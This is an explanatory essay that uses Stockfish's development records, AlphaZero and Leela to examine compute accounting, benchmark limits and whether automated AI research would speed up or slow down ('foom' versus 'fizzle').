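AI researchers can rarely test an idea with as little computing as chess programmers can. They have to train a model to test a new training method, and they can't repeat the largest training runs for every idea, so they usually try the method on small models and hope the result holds for larger ones. Stockfish's developers have a milder version of this problem because they test patches first in short games, but they can then check the results in games six times as long. Each long game takes about six times as much computing, but volunteers can supply it, and only patches that pass the first test need it.

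An experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) shows how a result from small models can mislead. The company gave AI agents an open problem in safety research, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to the larger models that the company sells.

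Developers also keep changing what they want AI systems to do. GPT-2's developers trained it to predict text, while by 2026 companies were competing to build systems that could work for hours on a software project. Text prediction is still a fairly good equivalent of a chess score because researchers can measure it precisely and automatically, which lets economists calculate how much less compute is now needed to match GPT-2. But a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily better at managing a long project, so researchers need other tests too.

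Those tests quickly become less useful as models approach the maximum score. SWE-bench gives a model real software and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests to check the model's fix. Anthropic reports that scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research from its code and data, they rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months.

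Some of the answers are also wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. The audit found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed. A single game of chess has no comparable problem, because a checkmate always counts as a win.

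Fishtest stays useful for longer partly because each patch has to beat the latest version of Stockfish, so every improvement makes the next test harder. A benchmark with fixed questions doesn't get harder as models improve unless someone writes new ones. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, has this problem. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks that take people "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Writing such tasks is slow, especially if someone has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a person.

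### AI research that does resemble chess

Some AI research has a fixed goal and a quick automatic score. Before each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

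This is much like submitting patches to Fishtest, and the rise from 3 to 52 in under a year is far faster than anything in the chess record. But the chess record measures improvement in the engine, while Anthropic's test measures improvement in the AI model doing the programming. The factor of 52 also depends on how much waste the original code contained. Stockfish's developers consider a speedup of 0.5% worth having because they have already removed most of the waste from their engine. Code for training the largest AI models has probably had similar attention, so a model that achieves a 52-fold speedup on the test may find far less to improve there.

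Tasks of this kind could still make up a large part of AI research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. If that were right, the model would have cut the time for each piece of work by at least three-quarters, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The saved time also includes ordinary programming and debugging, where results may be much harder to score than a program's speed.

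Decisions about what to do next in research are harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had chosen an unhelpful direction, and asked its models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person's choice or the model's was better. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

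In chess terms, a score of 64% is a lead of 100 Elo points, but with only 129 comparisons, the margin of error is about 60 points either way, whereas Fishtest routinely detects gains of 1 or 2 points. The judge's verdict is also an estimate, more like an engine's evaluation of a position than the result of a game. And because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the test can't show that the model has better judgement in general.

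Researchers can make more of their work resemble chess by writing better scoring rules. The safety problem Anthropic gave its agents was open-ended, but the agents could work on it because people had already chosen it and defined a score. People still have to decide what to measure and check that a high score means what they hoped. Anthropic acknowledges that its models are still much worse than skilled people at choosing goals.

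The share of research that nobody can yet score limits how much automation can speed up the whole. If half of a project's time goes on tasks that can be scored, like those in Fishtest, doing them instantly would only double its pace. If nine-tenths of the time goes on such tasks, the pace could rise tenfold, as long as researchers don't have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Nobody has measured how much time these tasks take in AI research as a whole. The proportion of code that a model writes is a poor substitute, since a few decisions about what to build can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

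## Is compute spent on playing chess comparable with compute spent on training AI?

Fishtest's volunteers ran a billion games in the year before Stockfish 15. Even at half a minute a game, those would have taken a single processor core at least 950 years. Hippke's and Christiano's estimates of chess progress count only the compute an engine uses while it plays, so they leave out all of this.

A chess program uses compute to choose each move. If it contains a neural network, its developers also use compute to train the network, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Developing the program takes further compute for testing patches, tuning settings and generating the training examples.

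In AI forecasting, effective compute usually refers to training. Ho and colleagues' estimate, for example, concerns the compute needed to train a language model, not to run it. A forecaster who compares a chess estimate with theirs is comparing the compute used to play chess with the compute used to train a model.

For most of their history, chess engines learned almost nothing. Programmers chose which features of a position mattered, such as pawn structure and king safety, and gave each a weight, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The engine evaluated a position by adding up the weighted features. Nearly all the compute that made such an engine strong went into search during the game.

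### AlphaZero moved compute into training

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes its neural network, which takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A tree search uses both to concentrate on promising moves.

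AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, searching before every move. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the game results and the moves that the search had preferred. The network gradually learned to predict without searching what had previously taken a search to find, which gave later searches a better starting point.

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate these games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, when it had completed 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the whole run must have taken about nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, using four TPUs and one minute a move, and won 28 and drew the rest. If all the TPUs were equally fast, the self-play used as much compute as AlphaZero would need for 700,000 moves in that match, or about 16 months of continuous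 play on four TPUs.

Node counts are a very poor measure of compute for a program like AlphaZero. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so by that measure AlphaZero used almost 900 times less compute. But Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, put a single evaluation by an AlphaZero network at 1.77 billion arithmetic operations. At that rate, AlphaZero did about 2 million operations for each position Stockfish examined, far more than Stockfish's processors could have performed.

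Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Monroe and Chalmers, who train networks for it, used 500 million games that an earlier network played against itself between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Each game had about 200 positions, and the earlier network searched 600 nodes per move. If each node needed one evaluation, generating the games took about 60 trillion evaluations.

Training the largest new network on those games meant processing about 15 billion positions on eight graphics processors. Although learning from a position takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, and the new network was about 2.4 times as large as the old one, generating the games still took around 500 times as much compute as the training. An analyst who counted only the final training run would miss nearly all the compute used to produce the network.

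### A trained network inside Stockfish

Networks as large as Leela's are too slow for an engine that examines millions of positions a second, so Stockfish's developers adopted the much smaller NNUE on 6 August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network was trained on millions of positions that had been evaluated by a moderately deep search. It therefore learned to estimate quickly what such a search would find, and Stockfish could search further from there.

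The version with the network was 93 points stronger than the version without it in 60,000 games at ten seconds a side, and 89 points stronger in 40,000 games at twenty seconds a side with eight threads per engine. Both gains already account for the network's lower speed.

Stockfish's developers soon found better training data. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish was now using a network trained on Leela's data. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) records the change and says the data came from self-play by Leela networks of several sizes. For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. They also wrote a program that could train a good network on a graphics processor in a couple of hours.

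By 2026, the training for Stockfish 18 could draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. That release gained up to 46 points over its predecessor, though improvements to the search also contributed. Stockfish is still stronger than Leela, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists their April 2026 CCRL ratings as 3652 and 3444. Stockfish benefits from Leela's compute-intensive evaluations without running Leela's network during a game.

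### What a rating list leaves out

On rating lists that use equal hardware, all of this appears as software progress. The processor in the test computer was the same before and after August 2020, so the whole gain from NNUE counts as better programming. That's the right way to count for someone who wants to know how well a new version will play on their laptop. But someone who wanted to reproduce the improvement from scratch would also need the computers that produced the training data.

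The missing compute was probably small at first. If the developers had scored 100 million positions at a twentieth of a second each, one processor core could have done it in about two months, using far less compute than a year of Fishtest. So the first 90 points came mostly from a good idea. The later networks depended on Leela's self-play, which took vastly more compute, and nobody has worked out how many of their rating points they would have gained without it.

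Hardware also influenced which ideas programmers tried. In *The future of computer chess*, one participant called NNUE a side effect of Leela's use of graphics processors and claimed that nobody had considered neural networks for chess before. The second claim is an exaggeration. Researchers had built chess programs with neural networks by the mid-1990s, although those programs did not displace handwritten evaluation. John Kominek replied that hardware and software form a "causal loop" and that one can't fully say which caused what.

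### Christiano's reason for leaving the networks out

Christiano avoided the versions of Stockfish with NNUE because he wanted to estimate what human research achieves. He explained in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that counting knowledge produced by large computers as software progress could greatly overstate the returns to research. He still thought it important to know how much that knowledge contributed.

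Networks also depend on modern hardware when they play. Hippke found that Leela lost more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow machines. On fast machines, Leela gained slightly more from extra compute than traditional engines did.

The commenter who gave the example of KataGo saw training on old hardware as the main obstacle, and the numbers support this even for a small network. By Hippke's figures, a good home processor from 2021 runs Stockfish 8 about 11,000 times faster than a 1995 Pentium, so a job that takes the newer chip two hours would take the Pentium more than two and a half years. Stockfish's training program needs a couple of hours on a graphics processor, which is much faster at this work than the 2021 chip, so the Pentium would take even longer. Someone with a 1995 computer might have been able to run a small network but could not practically have trained one.

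The commenter concluded that most of what Christiano wanted to measure is a matter of training neural networks, which we can't learn about from older chess programming. Christiano replied that this would be right if research on neural networks had nothing in common with other software research, but he had seen no evidence of that. If doubling research effort had doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If such returns turned out to be very rare, he would be more sceptical.

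His reply is reasonable, but it means forecasters can use the chess record only as one piece of evidence about how much research effort improves software. They can't use it to estimate a rate for converting reductions in the compute needed for play into reductions in the compute needed for training, because the engines Christiano compared did not learn in this way.

### How much playing compute can training replace?

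Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured such a rate for Hex, a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots. He then played the snapshots against one another, 1,024 games per pair, and set the rating scale by playing the best of them against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

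Over the range where networks were improving, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points. A network with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the games.

All the networks had trained with a search of 64 nodes per move. For the 9×9 board, Jones took some of the snapshots and let them search anywhere from 1 to 512 nodes when they played. More search made each snapshot stronger, up to a plateau. By comparing snapshots that reached the same rating in different ways, he found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the playing compute. For a fixed rating:

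playing compute ∝ 1 / (training compute)^1.18

The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 15, so doubling the training cuts the playing compute needed by a factor of about 2.3. If a network needs to search 512 nodes to reach a certain rating, it would need about 34 nodes with ten times the training, and two or three with 100 times. At around 200 times, it would reach the rating with a single node, and further training could not reduce the number of nodes.

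Jones was surprised that compute used during play and compute used in training could so easily replace each other, because he had thought compute was much less valuable during play. He suggested that a search during a game has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across every position that might arise.

Whether it is better to spend compute on training or on play depends on how often people use the network, because training happens only once. If AlphaZero's training took as much compute as playing 700,000 moves, and the Hex rate applied to chess, ten times the training would start to save compute overall after almost 7 million moves.

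But there is little reason to expect exactly that rate in chess. Jones's largest board had 81 cells, and a program could learn to play perfectly on it in under three hours using one graphics processor. His searches stopped at 512 nodes, while Stockfish searches millions. Hex also has no draws, which are one of the main things that compress ratings in chess. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which studied Connect Four and Pentago, warns that its results might not apply to AlphaZero on chess or Go, because those games are much larger and have different rules. If they do apply, DeepMind could have reached a higher rating in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. But larger networks are slower to run, which matters when the program has a time limit for each move.

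### Chess without search

DeepMind later tried to move all of the searching into training. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single computer 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the scores. To choose a move, the program scored each legal move once and played the best, without looking further ahead.

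The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, given the same twentieth of a second per legal move that it had used to produce the scores, reached 2713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the pools of opponents may not be comparable, and that other programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The program also had some help from search, because when its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, it checked them with Stockfish. Without this check, it sometimes switched between winning plans until the game ended in a draw.

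DeepMind's program needs a lot of computation even though it plays without search. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that it uses 427 billion operations per move, enough for an AlphaZero network to evaluate about 240 positions. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaZero rated 171 points higher than the program when it searched 400 positions. Monroe and Chalmers's own network played slightly better than DeepMind's with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. They credit a design suited to chess, but the two networks also learned from different data. The comparison also excludes the 60 trillion evaluations used to generate the Leela games.

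### Models that reason before they answer

Early language models answered immediately, so most of the interest was in the compute used to train them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 first write out a long series of intermediate steps, and they often do better when they write more. This is closer to how a classical chess engine works, since it plays better when given more time, with no change to the program. Forecasters call the compute a model uses to answer "inference compute".

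Extra training compute seems to replace less inference compute in OpenAI's o1 than in Hex. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more inference. At that rate, ten times the training replaces only about 3 times the inference, compared with 15 times in Hex.

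Epoch AI distrusts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few points. Better training methods can also change the slope a lot. In a separate study, one method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute. The two comparisons also differ in scope, since Jones varied all of the training while Ord considered only the reinforcement learning, which was a small fraction of the total for early reasoning models.

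In both cases, more search or reasoning can't fully make up for weak training. Jones's networks stopped improving when they searched further, and Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete tasks that earlier ones could not manage with any amount of inference. Reasoning in words has had limited success in chess. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level that way.

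The closest AI counterpart to a classical chess estimate is the fall in the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (short pieces of text) to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

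Those figures include cheaper hardware, so they should be compared with the combined gains from hardware and software in chess. Hippke's factors of 8 for hardware and 32 for software between 2013 and 2021 multiply to 256. If the processors cost about the same, the cost of playing at Stockfish 13's level halved every year. The cost of running AI models has recently fallen much faster.

Some of AI's efficiency gains, like those from Stockfish's networks, depend on compute that someone else used earlier. A company can use a large model to produce good examples of reasoning and train a smaller one to imitate them, much as Stockfish's developers did with Leela's evaluations. The small model then seems much more efficient when only the compute needed to run it is counted. Epoch AI also says such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so benchmarks may overstate the gain.

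Total spending has not fallen as answers have become cheaper, because developers keep using more compute at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for this. A model may think longer about the same task, or it may take on a larger task that needs more steps. Only the first is like giving a chess engine more time for each move, while the second is more like asking it to play more games.

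The larger tasks seem to explain most of the increase. In another analysis, Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown. If that's right, recent progress has not come mainly from paying for more and more reasoning per step. But AI companies still have to find enough chips to run all those tasks, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage soon if current trends continue. Stockfish's developers don't have this problem, because users run the engine on their own computers.

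## What does Stockfish suggest about AI research speeding itself up?

If chips become scarce, AI developers will depend more on better software, and AI systems may eventually do most of the work of improving it. Each improvement could then help produce the next, because more efficient AI researchers can do more research on the same computers. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and Stockfish's records are detailed enough to compare the two for chess.

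Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate how progress could slow down or speed up with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same computers can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the number of papers needed for each doubling instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. Those times never add up to more than 8 months, however many doublings we include, so the model, taken literally, gives infinite progress within 8 months. In practice, physical limits would stop progress somewhere.

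Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more. If it takes exactly twice as many, twice as many AI copies write them, so every doubling takes the same time.

### The law of motion

Economists describe the same balance with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

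The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. When β is positive, constant effort produces slower and slower growth.

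The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

r = λ/β

To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so effort has to grow in proportion to A^(1/r). Each time efficiency doubles, effort has to double if r is 1, but rise by only 41% if r is 2.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When their efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so E = cA, where c is a constant. Substituting this into the law of motion gives:

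(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on A is positive and every gain in efficiency speeds up growth, whereas every gain slows growth if λ is smaller. The threshold is λ = β, or r = 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" above the threshold and "fizzle" below it.

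### Estimating r from Stockfish's records

Researchers rarely have good enough data to estimate λ and β separately. They often know only the average growth of software efficiency over a decade or so. Effort and efficiency also tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Stockfish is an exception because the project measures the strength of new versions and keeps a public record of its tests.

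*Estimating Idea Production* used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength from 2013 onwards. It converted rating gains into efficiency with the formula exp(rating gain / 142.987), so a gain of 99 points counts as a doubling. It measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's volunteer testing network. It then fitted a version of the law of motion that includes random noise, and repeated the fit on 100 resampled datasets to estimate the uncertainty.

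| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | What the estimate implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Doubling efficiency slows growth by 28% if the number of tests stays the same |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the number of tests speeds up growth by 31% |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 | To keep growth steady, tests have to rise 2.3-fold for each doubling of efficiency |

The estimate of r is below 1, but only by a little more than one standard error. If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 12% chance that the true value is above 1. The result therefore favours a gradual slowdown but does not rule out acceleration.

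There is also some doubt about whether the number of tests affects progress at all. The paper compared its model with one in which λ is zero, so that Stockfish improves at a rate unrelated to testing. A statistical test favoured the model with testing (p = 0.004). When both models were fitted to the first 80% of the data, the model with testing gave the remaining data a likelihood about 16 times as high. This is reasonable evidence that testing matters, but the paper warns that a different model or additional controls could overturn the result.

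The introduction of the NNUE network in 2020 made the estimation harder because efficiency jumped by an amount that a model with ordinary, bell-shaped noise would treat as practically impossible. The paper therefore used a family of distributions that allows occasional large upward jumps, though jumps like the one in 2020 were still uncommon in its simulated histories. It also had to ensure that the first 80% of the data included the 2020 jump. Otherwise neither model would have learned that such jumps occur, and the comparison would have depended mainly on which model happened to give them a slightly higher probability.

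A better noise model can keep the NNUE jump from distorting the estimates, but it can't explain where the jump came from. Fishtest's count of tests leaves out the shogi programmers' work behind NNUE, so most of Stockfish's largest single improvement shows up as random noise in the fitted model.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, a problem economists call endogeneity. Developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas. A new technique might also make improvements easier to find and attract more developers. Tests and progress would then rise together even if the additional tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. It could instead be too low if developers test more when they are stuck. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes the amount of research but has no other connection with progress. The paper reports a search for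 such a variable that didn't turn up a convincing one.

### Why not simply divide the growth rates?

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year. The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the first rate by the second, which gives 2.4. That is nearly three times the fitted value and would put chess far above the threshold.

The division is only valid if efficiency and effort are both growing at rates that can continue. Under the law of motion, the growth rate of efficiency stays constant when λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of efficiency. With the fitted values for Stockfish, the two sides are far apart:

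0.392 × 23% ≈ 9%

0.476 × 55% ≈ 26%

At these average rates, the extra testing raised Stockfish's growth rate by about 9% a year while diminishing returns lowered it by about 26%, so the growth rate would have been falling by about 17% a year. In the long run, a 23% annual rise in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year (0.825 × 23%). Anyone who divides 55 by 23 is assuming that the faster early progress is permanent.

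If the volunteers had run the same number of tests every year, Stockfish would still have improved, because even a constant amount of research finds some improvements. The growth rate of tests would have been zero, so the division would have mistakenly given an infinite r. With the fitted β, efficiency would eventually have grown roughly in proportion to the square of time, which is far slower than explosive growth.

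### A slowdown can still be fast

An r below 1 means that progress in self-improving software eventually slows down, but the slowdown may be very gradual. The paper doesn't calculate how gradual, but its estimates can be used to do so if we assume that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency (A). The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(0.392−0.476), or A^(−0.084). After a tenfold gain, efficiency grows about 18% more slowly than at the start, since 10^(−0.084) ≈ 0.82. After a thousandfold gain, it still grows more than half as fast as at the start.

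Eth and Davidson make a similar point with an r of 0.7. They imagine that AI systems take over AI research and software efficiency first doubles in a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in less than a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before.

In the same example, if λ is set to 1, as Eth and Davidson do, the chess value of 0.825 makes each doubling take about 16% longer than the one before. Seven doublings fit into the first year, for a 128-fold gain. With the λ of 0.392 from Stockfish, each doubling takes only 6% longer than the one before, and nine fit into the year, for a gain of about 500-fold.

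The change in λ matters because r determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down. How quickly that happens depends on β − λ, which can differ between two fields with the same r. For someone concerned about the first year of automated research, the starting speed and λ may matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. But the one-month starting speed is an assumption, and nothing in the chess data supports it.

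### How many rating points is a doubling worth?

The estimate of r also depends heavily on the figure of 99 rating points per doubling, which a major Stockfish contributor recommended. If a doubling is really worth half as many points, Stockfish's rating gains represent twice as many doublings of efficiency. The number of tests stays the same, so each doubling of research effort has produced twice as many doublings of efficiency, and r is twice as large.

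More generally, if a doubling is worth k points, the corrected efficiency is A^(99/k). Putting this into the law of motion without noise leaves λ unchanged but multiplies β by k/99. The corrected value is therefore:

r = 0.825 × 99/k

This is greater than 1 whenever k is below about 82. Several measurements from earlier sections fall below that figure, as this table shows.

| Basis for the conversion | Points per doubling | Resulting r |
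|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 7, from its gain with 20% more time | 144 | 0.57 |
| Value used in the study | 99 | 0.825 |
| Thompson and colleagues' historical average | 73 | 1.12 |
| Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17, ten-second games | 64 | 1.28 |
| Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17, one-minute games | 41 | 2.0 |

The last two rows come from a direct check on the conversion. The study's formula would convert Stockfish 17's lead of about 165 points into a factor of 3.2. But Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long to catch up in the shorter games and 16 times as long in the longer ones, so the formula seems to underestimate the software gain considerably for these versions.

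Each row applies a single rate to the whole history, but the rate has almost certainly fallen as Stockfish improved, so neither 1.28 nor 2 should be taken as the value of r. A better calculation would give early rating gains a smaller compute equivalent and recent ones a larger one. Efficiency growth would then slow less than it does in the study's data, so β would probably be lower and r higher. Nobody seems to have published that calculation. Until someone does, the conversion adds at least as much uncertainty as the standard error of 0.15 and leaves it unclear whether r is above or below 1.

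### Does a Fishtest test measure people or computers?

A test on Fishtest needs a developer with an idea and volunteers with enough computers to play tens of thousands of games. The number of tests can rise because developers have more ideas or because volunteers lend more machines. The count therefore depends on both labour and computing power, and forecasters can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

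This matters because automated researchers would provide only the labour. The derivation of the threshold assumes that research effort doubles when AI systems become twice as efficient, but twice as many AI researchers would still have to run their experiments on the same computers. Epoch AI acknowledges that its model exaggerates the case for acceleration if progress depends on experiments and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need.

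Cunningham and colleagues use shares of spending to judge how much each input contributes to research, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Suppose, on that basis, that labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing for the other two-thirds. With computing fixed, doubling the AI workforce would raise research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). The value to compare with the threshold would then be r/3, which is 0.28 for Stockfish, and a tenfold efficiency gain would slow growth by about 55% instead of 18%.

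The true effect could be larger or smaller. If AI researchers can easily replace experiments with careful thought, a fixed supply of computing won't hold them back much, but if every new idea needs its own large experiment, extra researchers will soon have nothing to do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the existing attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for computing is inconclusive.

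Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power. Researchers could check experiments for bugs before running them, choose them more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that an experiment of a given size needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments.

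Stockfish's developers already use some of these methods, such as stopping tests early and trying patches in short games first. But making Stockfish more efficient hasn't reduced the computing power needed to test patches. The developers still give each engine a set amount of time per game, so greater efficiency produces stronger play instead of shorter tests. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes a similar number of games however strong the engine is. AI developers also tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models, and if they want to test ideas at the size of their best model, their experiments won't need less computing power either.

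The count of tests also excludes the Leela project's computing, which produced much of the training data for Stockfish's later networks. That computing grew from nothing to an enormous amount during the period, so including it would probably lower r. A broader measure, such as the number of people worldwide working on game-playing programs, might have grown more slowly than Fishtest, in which case using it would raise r. *Estimating Idea Production* discusses this choice between narrow and broad measures and finds no reliable way to settle it.

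### Is efficiency at playing chess the right output?

The threshold calculation depends on how efficiently a program runs. If an AI researcher takes half as much computing to run, a company can run twice as many. Stockfish's gains are of this kind, because a newer version can do the old version's job in less time. In this respect, chess fits the model better than image recognition, where Epoch AI's estimate of r concerns the computing needed for training.

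But AI software can also improve by becoming more capable, and a better researcher may be worth more than several extra copies of a worse one. Eth and Davidson suggest that counting improvements in capability could plausibly double r. Chess offers little help with this adjustment because chess engines don't design other engines. The study converts every improvement in Stockfish's play into an equivalent amount of computing, but its data don't cover how better software leads to more research, which the threshold depends on.

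### Would software keep improving on fixed hardware?

Stockfish's developers have never had to work with a fixed stock of computers. Good home processors became about 8 times faster between 2013 and 2021, and volunteers and users kept buying newer machines. If faster hardware made some of the software improvements possible, the fitted r includes their benefit as a return to research effort.

Eth and Davidson describe one way this could happen in AI. Whenever computers become much larger, researchers can look for algorithms that work at the new size, where nobody has yet found the easy improvements. On fixed hardware they would have to keep searching at the same size, and returns might diminish faster than they did in the historical data.

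Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme version in which algorithms help only if there is enough computing to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the capability of an AI model, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the amount of computing used to train it. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, doesn't increase C until T also grows. In that case, automated researchers could greatly improve algorithms without producing a more capable model.

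Chess engines show a mild form of this. Stockfish 17's advantage over Stockfish 14 is larger in longer games, and the neural network didn't help Stockfish 13 in very small searches. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have large computers. The same is true of Stockfish's developers, who tune the engine for the searches that matter in tournaments. If hardware stopped improving, they might find other improvements suited to the hardware they had. The historical record can't show how many, because nobody had a reason to look for them.

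### How forecasters have used the estimate

In its summary of the study, Epoch AI described the chess result as "weak evidence against 'foom'" if AI research resembles chess programming. The central estimates for the other four software fields were all above 1, but Epoch AI gave Stockfish more weight because the chess data were the best. Overall, it concluded that the estimates allow for software that accelerates by itself but don't provide strong evidence for it. It considered acceleration more likely if the stock of computers also grows.

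Eth and Davidson made the opposite choice a year later. They list the chess estimate, rounded to 0.8, but expect it to be less relevant to advanced AI than the image recognition estimate of 1.4. After allowing for better capabilities and for techniques that improve a model after its main training, they put r at roughly 1 to 4. They reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed.

That range depends heavily on whether the calculation starts from image recognition or chess. Scaling it down by the ratio of the chess estimate to the image-recognition estimate gives 0.3 to 1.2, most of which is below the threshold. Image recognition is closer to modern AI in its methods, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the study had a detailed history for Stockfish and only an average growth rate for image recognition, so Eth and Davidson's more relevant starting point rests on much weaker data.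 Their adjustments are also rough judgements, and together they change r by more than the difference between the two fields' estimates.

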